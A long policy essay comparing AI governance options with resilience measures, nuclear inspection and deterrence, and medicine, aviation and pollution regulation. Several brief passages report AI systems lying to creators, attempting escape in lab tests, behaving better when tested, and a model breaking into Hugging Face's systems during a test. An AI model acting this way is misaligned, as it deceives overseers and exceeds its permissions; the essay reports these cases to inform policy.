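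Engineers also have to understand what went wrong. Soares and Yudkowsky of MIRI give the example of Apollo 1, a spacecraft that caught fire during a launch rehearsal in 1967, killing its crew of three. NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaky coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven crews that later set out to land on the Moon succeeded. Soares and Yudkowsky argue that AI companies respond to bad behaviour by retraining a model until the behaviour becomes rare, without learning what caused it. They think nobody can do a detailed failure analysis of an AI's mind.

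Researchers have sometimes found at least part of the cause when an AI model misbehaves. Dung and Mai describe experiments in which models that had learned to write insecure computer code also began to behave badly in unrelated areas. Other researchers linked this to internal representations of "evil" characters that the models had picked up earlier in training. This is much less precise than tracing a fire to a faulty wire, but it is more than trial and error. Better diagnosis would make incident reports more useful, so funding that research is itself a worthwhile modest measure.

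### The case for resilience

*AI as Normal Technology* offers the fullest defence of modest measures. By "normal", Narayanan and Kapoor mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed societies enormously but over decades. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would give people time to adapt.

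This argument relies on an analogy with electricity. It supports the conclusion only if AI will be delayed for the same reason, which was the time people took to reorganise. That seems likely in hospitals and courts but is less clear in AI research, where AI systems already do much of the work and mistakes are less serious.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, a society's capacity to deal with harm, by preparing in advance to limit the damage. They suggest measures such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, reporting of harmful incidents, more technical expertise in government, and stronger defences against cyberattacks and bioweapons. These would help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology.

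They oppose policies that restrict powerful AI to a few developers, including licensing and export controls. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and training costs keep falling, so enforcement would become harder and more intrusive. They also argue that restriction would itself create a common cause of failure. If thousands of applications relied on one of the few permitted models, a flaw in that model would expose them all, much as computer worms in the 2000s were able to spread widely because so many people used Microsoft Windows.

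But some measures for resilience would make a superintelligence harder to control, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. Releasing models for anyone to download gives defenders better tools and prevents a monopoly, but the models can't be recalled. Licensing keeps models easier to control, but it limits defenders' access to them and makes a monopoly more likely. Legislators therefore can't adopt every proposal and expect the benefits to add up, because some measures weaken others.

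Their answer to competition between developers is more encouraging. Companies have often cut corners on safety to beat their rivals, as in US meatpacking, mining, steamboats and garment factories. These races ended once regulation made companies bear the costs of poor safety. In self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and now leads the field, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence. A company can bear the cost of a crash but can't compensate anyone for extinction, so regulators would have to penalise AI companies for careless practices before a catastrophe, as they already do when they inspect food factories.

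Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) updated the argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November to announce a new research organisation, STABL. They call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They still think human and organisational change will determine how quickly its effects appear. They favour a broad range of defences, of which making the models themselves safe is only one, and call resilience the most neglected.

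Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions as well as protect them. In medicine, for example, some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and sceptics reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask instead whether trials could become faster and more efficient. The same question applies to safety rules, because a regulator that takes five years to update a standard is a weak layer of protection, however good the standard was at first.

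Critics of *AI as Normal Technology* think it badly underestimates superintelligence. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain the essay's popularity, but it isn't evidence that the essay is wrong.

A better objection is that AI can cause harm before it is deployed. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risks come mainly from deploying AI, not from developing it, so slow adoption protects people even if the technology improves fast. But the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems did so during a test, before anyone had adopted it. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks would not help in such a case, though resilience would, because better computer security might have kept the model out.

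Resilience also takes time to build. Governments cannot quickly replace vulnerable software in power grids or train thousands of technical officials. If the shortest forecasts for advanced AI are right, most of this work will come too late unless AI development slows down.

### Do weak rules lead to strong ones?

Weak rules could also make stronger ones possible later. Even people who want an international ban on superintelligence have reasons to support disclosure laws. A government can't enforce a ban without knowing who is capable of building such a system, and reporting requirements help it find out. A public safety body could enforce later laws. Whistleblowers and published test results can reveal alarming behaviour and so increase support for stronger action.

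The value of each rule depends on what might follow it. Requiring companies to announce large training runs does very little by itself, but a government would need those announcements before it could restrict the runs. Safety tests can set a threshold for a future shutdown law, although they become less reliable as models get better at recognising when they are being tested. Requiring companies to publish and follow a safety framework could backfire if they respond by promising less.

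Opponents of this approach worry that passing weak rules will leave less political will for strong ones. Politicians may feel they have dealt with the problem, and campaigners may spend years on a bill that would not prevent a catastrophe. A group that calls for a global halt and then praises a transparency law may also confuse its supporters.

The wasted effort seems a smaller problem than it sounds, at least for recent laws. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act were not competing with stronger bills when legislators voted on them, and publicly supporting a bill takes little effort. Many groups that campaign mainly for stronger measures endorsed these laws. The choice is harder for an organisation that must decide what its lobbyists will work on for the next two years, and that organisation has a good reason to choose the stronger measure if superintelligence is close.

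There is little evidence on whether small steps lead to large ones. Psychologists have studied a similar "foot-in-the-door" effect, in which someone who agrees to a small request becomes more willing to agree to a bigger one. Beaman and colleagues reviewed fifteen years of this research in 1983 and found mixed results, including some in the opposite direction. An individual's decision to put a sign in a window is also a poor guide to how a legislature will act, because companies lobby legislatures against the second request.

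Past laws don't settle whether modest rules lead to stronger ones either. US governments first required carmakers to install seat belts and later required people to wear them. California passed a transparency law in 2025 and was considering emergency shutdown powers a year later. Both cases fit the hopeful view, but public concern about the danger could have produced both the weaker and the stronger measures, and picking examples this way misses the weak rules that never led to anything stronger. Advocates should therefore judge a modest rule mainly by its direct effects and by what it makes practical later, and give little weight to guesses about political momentum.

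### Would a warning disaster help?

Soares and Yudkowsky doubt the common expectation that a "warning shot", a frightening but survivable AI disaster, would create the will for strong rules. They recall people saying in about 2010 that the world would surely take notice if an AI ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. AI systems have since done both in laboratory tests, and the public barely reacted. Soares and Yudkowsky suggest that this was partly because the systems misbehaved only some of the time and in contrived scenarios. They expect that somewhat more competent attempts in future won't seem like news either.

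Soares and Yudkowsky's main example of a wasted warning is COVID-19. Before the pandemic, biosecurity experts worried about laboratory leaks and gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Scientists still disagree about whether a leak caused the pandemic. Soares and Yudkowsky argue that even a small chance that one did should have been enough reason to ban the riskiest experiments, especially as few researchers do them and the benefits have been negligible. In August 2025 such research was continuing largely unchecked around the world, although the US government was moving to stop funding it.

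Soares and Yudkowsky also cite the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a shock that did produce drastic action. Afterwards, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks. Some officials had already wanted to do so, and the attacks gave them an opportunity. Soares and Yudkowsky conclude that a disaster tends to help whoever has a plan ready, so people who want to halt the race to superintelligence should prepare theirs now.

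Some warnings have led to sensible rules. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. The crash led to new curbs, including circuit breakers that automatically halt trading. They also contrast transport with social media. When a self-driving car hits someone, investigators can usually trace the harm to the product, and the company suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does, and regulators have been slow to act.

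This difference may also explain the response to COVID-19, since nobody has established where the virus came from. If so, a warning shot from AI is most likely to produce a good rule when investigators can quickly show which system caused the harm and how. Modest laws can help them do this. New York's requirement to report serious incidents within 72 hours gives investigators an early start. A further requirement to preserve the system and its records would let them examine what it did while the public still cares.

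## What do nuclear comparisons support, and where do they mislead?

Governments built today's nuclear controls after atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945. Many supporters of strong AI rules want to borrow from those controls before a comparable disaster happens. But nuclear history includes weapons, treaties between rival states, and commercial power stations, and the rules for one would make little sense for another.

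*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases, preprints and the web for works in English, then added more from reference lists. Each work had to be mainly about AI risks or governance, examine a nuclear case or theory in some depth, and make recommendations.

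The works cover the early years of a transformative technology, security strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and safety regulation within one country. Researchers who study international institutions mostly doubt that anyone could simply copy a nuclear one, while those who study domestic regulation are more optimistic. Hatz's main finding is that nuclear history can inform AI policy even where the technologies differ. Researchers can draw on it for precise terms for rivalry and deterrence, lessons from failed policies, and evidence that governments have sometimes taken radical proposals seriously.

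This finding is sound but modest. Hatz selected works by people who already thought nuclear history was worth studying, so the review cannot show whether they would have learned more from another industry. A borrowed concept may also help people think clearly about a policy without giving them reason to expect the policy to work.

### Lessons from the 1940s

Before anyone had built an atomic bomb, the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to keep their research on nuclear fission secret. He had limited success at best, according to a 2015 study that Hatz discusses. The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the bomb, was far more secretive, yet Soviet spies infiltrated it. Toby Ord concludes that AI developers should not leave safety work until just before they achieve powerful AI, because their main ideas would leak and rivals would be close behind. This is a problem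 for Nick Bostrom's suggestion that developers should reach a capable system quickly and then pause, since a rival who had stolen the ideas might not pause.

In 1946, the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. An international body would have controlled the raw materials for nuclear energy and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The superpowers later agreed on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), but by then each could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. One study in Hatz's review infers that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead.

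### Inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes the bargain under which countries let the agency's inspectors in. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In return, the nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament and to share peaceful nuclear technology with states that accept inspection.

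Each country declares its nuclear material, and the IAEA then checks whether the declaration is correct and complete. Inspectors check correctness by counting and measuring the material, and by using seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. They check completeness by looking for undeclared sites, using satellite images and environmental samples that can contain traces of nuclear material. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) starts from the same distinction. Completeness is harder to check, because inspectors can visit every data center on a list without learning about one that isn't on it.

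*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) pairs the IAEA's methods with AI counterparts. A chip registry would correspond to nuclear material accounting, monitoring of electricity use to environmental sampling, and controls on chip suppliers to limits on uranium enrichment. Much of the ideal technology for verification does not exist yet, but Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors with physical access to data centers could often manage without it.

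Nuclear verification depends on the forbidden activity requiring something physical that inspectors can find and measure. As *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out, nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure the ratios of isotopes in a sample. Without an equivalent, an "IAEA for AI" would have the agency's structure but not its ability to verify compliance.

Chips are partly comparable to nuclear material, since they can be counted and a few companies make nearly all the advanced ones. But they are not radioactive, so a hidden stock is harder to detect. And once a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), other people can copy the model without repeating the training that inspectors were watching for.

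With AI, the amount that inspectors need to look for also changes over time. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb, and the physics of a bomb does not change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a dangerous AI system takes 100,000 chips today and that better algorithms cut the requirement to a third each year. It would take about 11,000 chips after two years and about 1,200 after four. An agency that could reliably find a stockpile of 100,000 chips might have no chance of finding one of 1,200.

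The IAEA's record suggests that inspectors can detect violations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) credits the agency with uncovering undeclared enrichment facilities in Iran in the early 2000s and discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in the 1990s. But the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, is voluntary, and detection did not stop North Korea from leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and testing a bomb in 2006. Other governments had more than a decade to prevent that test after the discrepancies were found. If an AI training run takes only months, they will have much less time to respond to a violation.

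Setting up an inspection system is slow. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not take effect until 1970. Anyone who expects to need such a system for AI within ten years therefore has a strong reason to start negotiating before governments agree on exactly what to forbid.

In July 2026, Sam Altman proposed a different kind of "IAEA for AI". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), it would be an American-led forum that certifies countries, companies and safety standards, and withholds access to leading models and markets from those that do not comply. The proposal draws more on the NPT's bargain than on its inspections, and it works only if other countries badly want what the forum offers. China, which is probably only months behind the United States, might prefer to rely on its own models. It could also object to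 American leadership for much the same reason the Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists doubt that rivals will agree to inspection in time and take nuclear deterrence as their model instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, in which neither side launches a nuclear attack because the other could still retaliate.

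Under MAIM, a country that sees a rival close to superintelligence fears that the rival will dominate it or lose control of the system. It therefore threatens to sabotage the project, perhaps starting with a minor cyberattack and escalating if the rival carries on. The rival expects this and holds back. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that such threats are credible because leading data centers are too big and too hot to hide underground easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and the chip supply chain is fragile.

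This differs from nuclear deterrence, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out the contrast with a formula. A country gains by striking first only if victory is worth more than (*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) / *π*, where *π* is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used, *D* is the damage from retaliation, and *I* is the cost of trying. If *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, victory must be worth more than 102 when the strike has an even chance of working, and more than 910 when it has a 10% chance. Submarines and hidden missiles therefore deter a first strike by making it unlikely to succeed.

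In the paper's model of a race to human-level AI, the loser cannot retaliate. Waiting offers no safety, because a winner who controls the AI dominates everyone else, and if the winner loses control, both are ruined.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that AI has no equivalent of nuclear retaliation, but argue that MAIM does not need one. Under MAIM, a country would disrupt a rival's project before it succeeded, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. They call the parallel with mutual assured destruction a teaching aid and base their case on features of AI. This is the right way to defend MAIM by Bartha's test, but it means that the long record of nuclear deterrence provides little evidence that MAIM would work.

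MAIM depends instead on countries being able to detect a dangerous project in time, damage it, and convince the country running it that the project isn't worth attempting. Researchers at the think tank RAND doubt the last condition. They argue that a country loses its project whether it gives up or is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Suppose success is worth 100, giving up is worth 0, and sabotage has a 90% chance of stopping the project. If sabotage leaves the country no worse off than giving up would, trying is worth 10 on average. Sabotage deters the country only if it does more than about 11 units of additional harm, and that extra harm could start a war.

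Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful even when it fails to deter. A country that expects attacks must spend money protecting its data centers, which slows its research, and if it refuses to negotiate, it reveals its intentions. They also think that threats tied to the riskiest methods would push countries towards safer ones. These points are reasonable, but they support MAIM more as a way to delay superintelligence than to prevent it.

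The hardest part of deterring dangerous AI research may be detecting it in time. Hendrycks and Khoja want countries to treat fully autonomous AI research as the line that rivals must not cross. David Abecassis of MIRI warns that such research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years, and that deterrence can work without a precise line, as it seems to for cyberattacks on the American power grid. But METR's estimate of how much AI sped up work at Anthropic was very uncertain, even with access to the company's internal data. Foreign spies would find it even harder to tell whether AI was helping with the research or doing all of it.

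*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that better hardware and algorithms would probably make this kind of deterrence temporary, and that an attack on a data center could escalate to nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja say that unrestrained racing carries similar dangers. They want MAIM to last only some years, until countries can verify each other's behaviour. If so, both deterrence and inspection eventually depend on verification, so a government attracted to MAIM should fund verification research now.

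### The safety of nuclear power stations

People who compare AI with nuclear power plants have less drastic rules in mind. In *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, Chen (2026) reports that OpenAI's former safety lead wants the release of leading models to involve "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning".

Nuclear regulators also put the burden of proof on the operator, who must show that the risks are below a limit set in advance. Several researchers in Hatz's review want the same requirement for AI developers. It would be much stricter than a disclosure law such as California's SB 53.

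The approach works for reactors because engineers can calculate the risk reasonably well by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, which they know from decades of records. American regulators have long aimed for no more than one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. With about 94 reactors in the country, that would mean one such accident roughly every 106 years.

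AI developers have no failure rates comparable to those for nuclear plant components, and an AI model, unlike a pump, may behave better when it is being tested. If a regulator demanded the same proof of safety from AI developers today, it would have to block every highly capable model or accept numbers based mostly on opinion. Supporters of a ban may welcome blocking these models, but they should then defend that policy as a ban. For less dangerous systems, the regulator could ask for weaker evidence and tighten the standard as testing improves.

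Regulators are also changing the nuclear rules that people want to copy. Operators have traditionally had to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", even when it was already below the legal limit. In POWER Magazine's *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era* (2026), the chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defends dropping this principle in favour of clear, graded dose limits. Guerra and Khlaaf argue in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) that such changes undermine nuclear safety to power AI. The older principle would be easier to apply to AI than dose limits, because nobody has a unit for measuring how dangerous a model is, and a developer can take every reasonable precaution without one.

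The nuclear industry also polices itself. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to oversee safety at their own plants. Every US utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to it, and the country has not had a nuclear accident since, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman*. Government regulators also tightened their rules after Three Mile Island, so INPO is not solely responsible for that record.

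Akhil Bhardwaj recommends this example to AI companies. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, he argues that they are hostages of one another, since one company's disaster could make the public lose trust in all of them. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* also defends voluntary safety bodies for AI, and notes that companies have already formed one, the Frontier Model Forum.

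A body like INPO needs members who share a reputation and expect to be in business for decades. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several nuclear start-ups are reluctant to join INPO. The AI industry has many more newcomers, and some of them release models that anyone can download. Self-regulation could still spread good practice among the largest AI companies, but INPO has always worked alongside a government regulator that can shut a plant down, so its success does not justify doing without one.

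### How well AI matches

The three models succeed or fail on a handful of features, which critics of the comparison have examined in some detail.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI | Effect on the case for control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce materials | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips, in numbers that fall as algorithms improve | Control is harder and may not last |
| Detectability | Large facilities and radioactive traces | Large data centers, but copied models are easy to hide | Control has to come before release |
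| Number of actors | A few states | Many companies and countries, with few at the forefront | Agreement and enforcement are harder |
| Civilian value | Power stations do not need bomb-grade material | The same model can design medicines or poisons | Restrictions cost more, which favours weaker control |
| Acting for itself | A bomb has no aims | A capable system might resist control | Favours stronger control |

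In *AI and the A-bomb*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Klyman and Piliero (2024) accept that AI and nuclear technology both need finite physical inputs, but they think the important similarities end there. A country can run a reactor without the enrichment or reprocessing that a bomb requires, so inspectors can tell a civilian program from a weapons program. They have no comparable way to tell a helpful AI model from a harmful one. AI is also more widely available. In 2023, companies built 51 notable machine learning models and governments built two. Users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it further.

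Klyman and Piliero would rather restrain what countries do with AI than try to contain it. They cite a Cold War agreement between the American and Soviet navies that limited dangerous manoeuvres at sea without limiting the ships themselves. They also want companies to assess risks in secure facilities before they deploy a model. Agreements about behaviour adapt well to new technology, but they can be fragile. In 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping pledged not to steal intellectual property by hacking, and by 2018 US officials were accusing China of breaking that pledge. A promise about countries' behaviour also wouldn't help if the AI system itself caused the harm.

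*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) goes further. It appeared in AI Frontiers, an online publication edited by Hendrycks, who himself favours the nuclear comparison. It describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get. It argues that chips don't meet this condition, because smugglers already move them to China and Chinese companies may learn to make their own. It adds that even one old nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually. It recommends strengthening bodies that set standards instead, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

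Much of this is right about present-day AI, but the article concedes two points that matter for superintelligence. It accepts that superintelligence, a concept it calls ambiguous and unproven, might give its creator a lasting advantage, much as the bomb did. It also accepts that export controls delay competitors. Supporters of a pause mostly want time, so a control that works for five years could be very valuable to them even if it eventually fails.

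Defenders of the comparison give a similar reply about inspection. According to one study in Hatz's review, checking AI agreements need not be harder than checking nuclear ones, provided negotiators focus on chips and develop the methods in advance. This seems plausible for the largest training runs but much less so for models already in circulation.

Critics also tend to treat every difference between AI and nuclear weapons as a reason for milder rules, although several of these differences show only that strict rules would be hard to enforce. A model that anyone can copy forever is harder to control than a bomb, but it is no less dangerous, and governments have more reason to act before its release. AI's civilian value does support milder rules, because restrictions would sacrifice some of that value even if they were easy to enforce. The possibility that an AI system could act on its own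 is a reason for stricter rules, but it gets little attention in either article. Nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that stay where their owners put them, whereas a country that won the race to superintelligence might not control what it had built.

### Is the comparison steering policy off course?

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (War on the Rocks, 2026), Rebecca Gibbons argues that analysts comparing AI with nuclear weapons have neglected command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project itself. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of AI companies also make decisions that could eventually harm millions of people. But releasing a model, unlike launching a nuclear weapon, gives the public a powerful tool, and most of the harm would come later, through other people's misuse.

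Although Gibbons criticizes the comparison, she finds it useful as a warning against giving individuals so much power. Some nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to approve a launch, and members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's authority to strike first. Legislators could apply the same idea to AI by requiring someone other than a company's chief executive to approve the release of a dangerous model. Gibbons concludes more broadly that the US government needs more time to address the threats from advanced AI, so her criticism of the comparison is not an argument for leaving AI unregulated.

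People who want the United States to develop advanced AI quickly invoke the Manhattan Project. In 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a similar programme to acquire advanced AI, and in 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". But AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* uses the same history to argue against a race, which it calls the "Manhattan Trap". The American monopoly on the bomb lasted only four years, and a long arms race followed. Anyone who expects superintelligence to give a country permanent dominance would have to explain why its lead would last longer than the American lead in nuclear weapons did.

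The comparison can also make people too confident. The historian Adam Tooze (2026) objects in *Against historic normalization* that analogies with the past often reassure people implicitly. He gives the nuclear arms race as an example, because everyone knows that it "was managed". Avoiding nuclear war so far is weaker evidence of good management than it seems, and it doesn't show that a second arms race would be safe. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in every year since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the world would still have had about a 46% chance of reaching 2026 without one.

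Comparing AI with nuclear war can mislead even about the size of the danger. The 2023 statement on extinction ranked the two together, but *Today’s AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, suggests nuclear winter as a closer match. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would cool the climate and ruin harvests far from any explosion. The harm would spread through a chain of uncertain effects, which people could interrupt at several points, for example by storing food. This comparison fits the misuse of AI and the failure of systems that depend on it, but it fits a sudden loss of control to a superintelligence much less well. A nuclear launch may be a closer match for that case.

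In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that learning to govern AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks and should come first. Nuclear practice gives this some support, since the IAEA verifies and reports while national authorities regulate plants and guard nuclear material. A government that cannot inspect its own AI companies has little to offer in a treaty. But if the shortest forecasts for advanced AI are right, governments will have to develop domestic oversight and international frameworks at the same time.

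## Why do medicines, aircraft, pollution and pandemics suggest different rules?

Governments overseeing AI companies at home can copy rules from many industries, and their choice of industry will largely determine the kind of law they get. In *Regulatory Analogies, LLMs, and Generative AI*, law professor Goodman describes four proposed models: nuclear weapons, consumer products, medicines and pollution. People who favour the medicine model want a regulator to check AI systems before release, while pollution law offers a mixture of tools. Goodman expects legislators to borrow from many precedents without committing to any one.

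The models differ most in who bears the burden of proof. A company cannot sell a new drug if nobody knows whether it is safe, but it can usually sell an old industrial chemical whose safety is just as uncertain. People know so little about the risks of advanced AI that the choice of who bears this burden could decide most cases.

| Comparison | Who must prove what, and when | Knowledge behind the rules | What a similar law would require of an AI developer |
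|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | The maker, before sale: that the benefits outweigh the harms | Trials on thousands of patients | Independent trials of each model before release |
| Aircraft | The maker, before passengers fly: that the design meets detailed standards. Public investigators look for the cause of any crash | Physics, tests of parts, past accidents | Certification, reliable records, cooperation with investigators |
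| Pollution | Often the government or the victims, once the substance is in use: that it does harm | Animal experiments, measurements of exposure, illness statistics | Measuring and reporting harm, staying within limits, paying for damage |
| Pandemics | Governments act on early signs and justify their measures later | Disease surveillance, laboratory tests | Secure containment, very fast reporting, obedience to emergency orders |

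### Medicines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug only after the company has tested it on people, usually in three phases. The first typically involves a few dozen volunteers and the last up to several thousand patients. Since 1962, companies have had to prove that their drugs are effective as well as safe. Congress added the effectiveness requirement after thalidomide, which pregnant women took for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe.

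In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton proposed a similar system for AI. He told a podcast that a drug company must convince the FDA before it sells anything, at a cost of around a billion dollars, and that AI companies should face at least as much. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), OpenAI had just shelved its newest model because tests raised doubts about whether it followed instructions and stayed within its permissions. Hinton wants a regulator to make such decisions instead of the company.

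Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave US lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government act against an advanced model only if the risk was imminent and catastrophic, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. If nobody could tell whether a model was dangerous, the bill would let it stay on the market, whereas Hinton's rule would keep it off.

Max Tegmark compared AI to medicine before a committee of Canada's House of Commons in early 2026 (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*). He began by saying that a health inspector who finds 52 rats in a café's kitchen can stop the owner from selling sandwiches, but the owner could then legally sell an AI girlfriend for 12-year-olds or release a superintelligence. Tegmark asked Canada to treat AI companies like companies in any other industry. Before selling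 a chatbot for children, they would have to run "quick clinical trials", as a drug company has to check that a new pill for children does not make them suicidal.

Tegmark wants companies to convince independent, government-appointed experts that a product's benefits outweigh its harms. According to openparliament.ca, he would start with child safety because it has the most political support. He would later add other standards, for example that a product must not teach terrorists to make bioweapons or be able to overthrow the government.

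This could lead to very strict rules, even though it sounds like an ordinary request. Tegmark told the committee that nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI product meets the later standards. David Krueger, a computer scientist who testified beside him, said that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If they are right, the safety standard would in effect ban superintelligence, because no company could get approval until somebody learned how to prove safety. Legislators who like the comparison with sandwiches may therefore be voting for such a ban, which Tegmark's colleague Anthony Aguirre openly asked for at the same hearing.

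On 4 December 2026, Tegmark's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, published a proposal called the *AI Threat Prevention Act*. It would require independent safety testing before companies use or deploy AI systems, and it would separately ban the most dangerous ones. The US government has been working on a much milder plan for voluntary reviews before release, which was nearly finished in July according to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026).

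Clinical trials would suit a children's chatbot better than a superintelligence. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 2% of teenagers in a trial would have suicidal thoughts without the chatbot and 3% would with it. Researchers would need about 3,800 teenagers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would be a large drug trial, but a company with millions of users could easily recruit that many.

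Rare harms are much harder to rule out. If 3,000 people take part in a trial and none suffers a particular harm, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that it affects fewer than about 1 person in 1,000. To bring that limit down to one in a million for an AI model, a company would need about 3 million uses without a case. Even that would prove little if the model, unlike a drug, could detect a trial and behave better during it. A drug also stays the same after approval, whereas companies keep changing their models.

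*How should AI be regulated?*, a 2025 essay, objects that most products have effects too diffuse for a trial. It would prefer the government to bring companies and the other people affected together to negotiate standards. For example, they might agree to watermark AI-written text so that teachers could recognise it. This approach seems right for cheating at school, because no single company would add a watermark if its rivals did not. But the objection doesn't apply to every harm, since researchers could measure suicidal thoughts in a trial.

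### Aircraft

Aviation regulators check designs before anyone flies and learn from the accidents that happen anyway. To get a large airliner certified in the United States, a manufacturer has to show that any failure that would destroy the aircraft has at most about a one-in-a-billion chance of happening per hour of flight. Nobody could test this by flying, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers calculate the probability from tests of the parts, and design the aircraft so that no single fault can bring it down.

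After a crash, a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, looks for the cause. It has no power to punish anyone, and courts cannot use its reports in lawsuits for damages. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can then order airlines to fix the fault in every aircraft of the same type.

Certification and the response to accidents both failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet, but the aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

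Legislators writing AI rules can learn from both mistakes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said in July that the industry and the Trump administration might soon agree on a regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers. Such a body could hire experts more easily than a government can, but if AI companies controlled it, they would be checking their own work, as Boeing did. The delay after the first crash is another reason to decide in advance which incidents should take a model out of service.

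Aviation's certification process would be difficult to copy for AI, because engineers trace safety-critical aircraft software back to written requirements, and nobody can do that for the billions of numbers in a trained model. Accident investigation would be easier, provided investigators had something like a flight recorder. According to IT之家, OpenAI's head of safety systems said the company's GPT-6.1 Astra model still had weaknesses in respecting permissions and logging its behaviour. A flight recorder is useful because it works independently of the pilot, so an AI system's records should not depend on the system's own account of what it did.

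### Pollution

People have often used a pollutant for decades before discovering that it was harmful. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* gives the example of PFAS, a family of long-lasting synthetic chemicals. Around 1961, toxicologists at the manufacturer DuPont found that low doses seemed to enlarge rats' livers. The company suppressed the evidence, and PFAS ended up in raincoats, food packaging, water supplies and human blood before public research identified the danger.

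The essay suggests that some of AI's harms could build up in the same way. An applicant can complain if an automated hiring system rejects them outright. But if the system always ranks certain applicants a little lower, nobody can see the harm in any one decision, even though it may end up just as serious.

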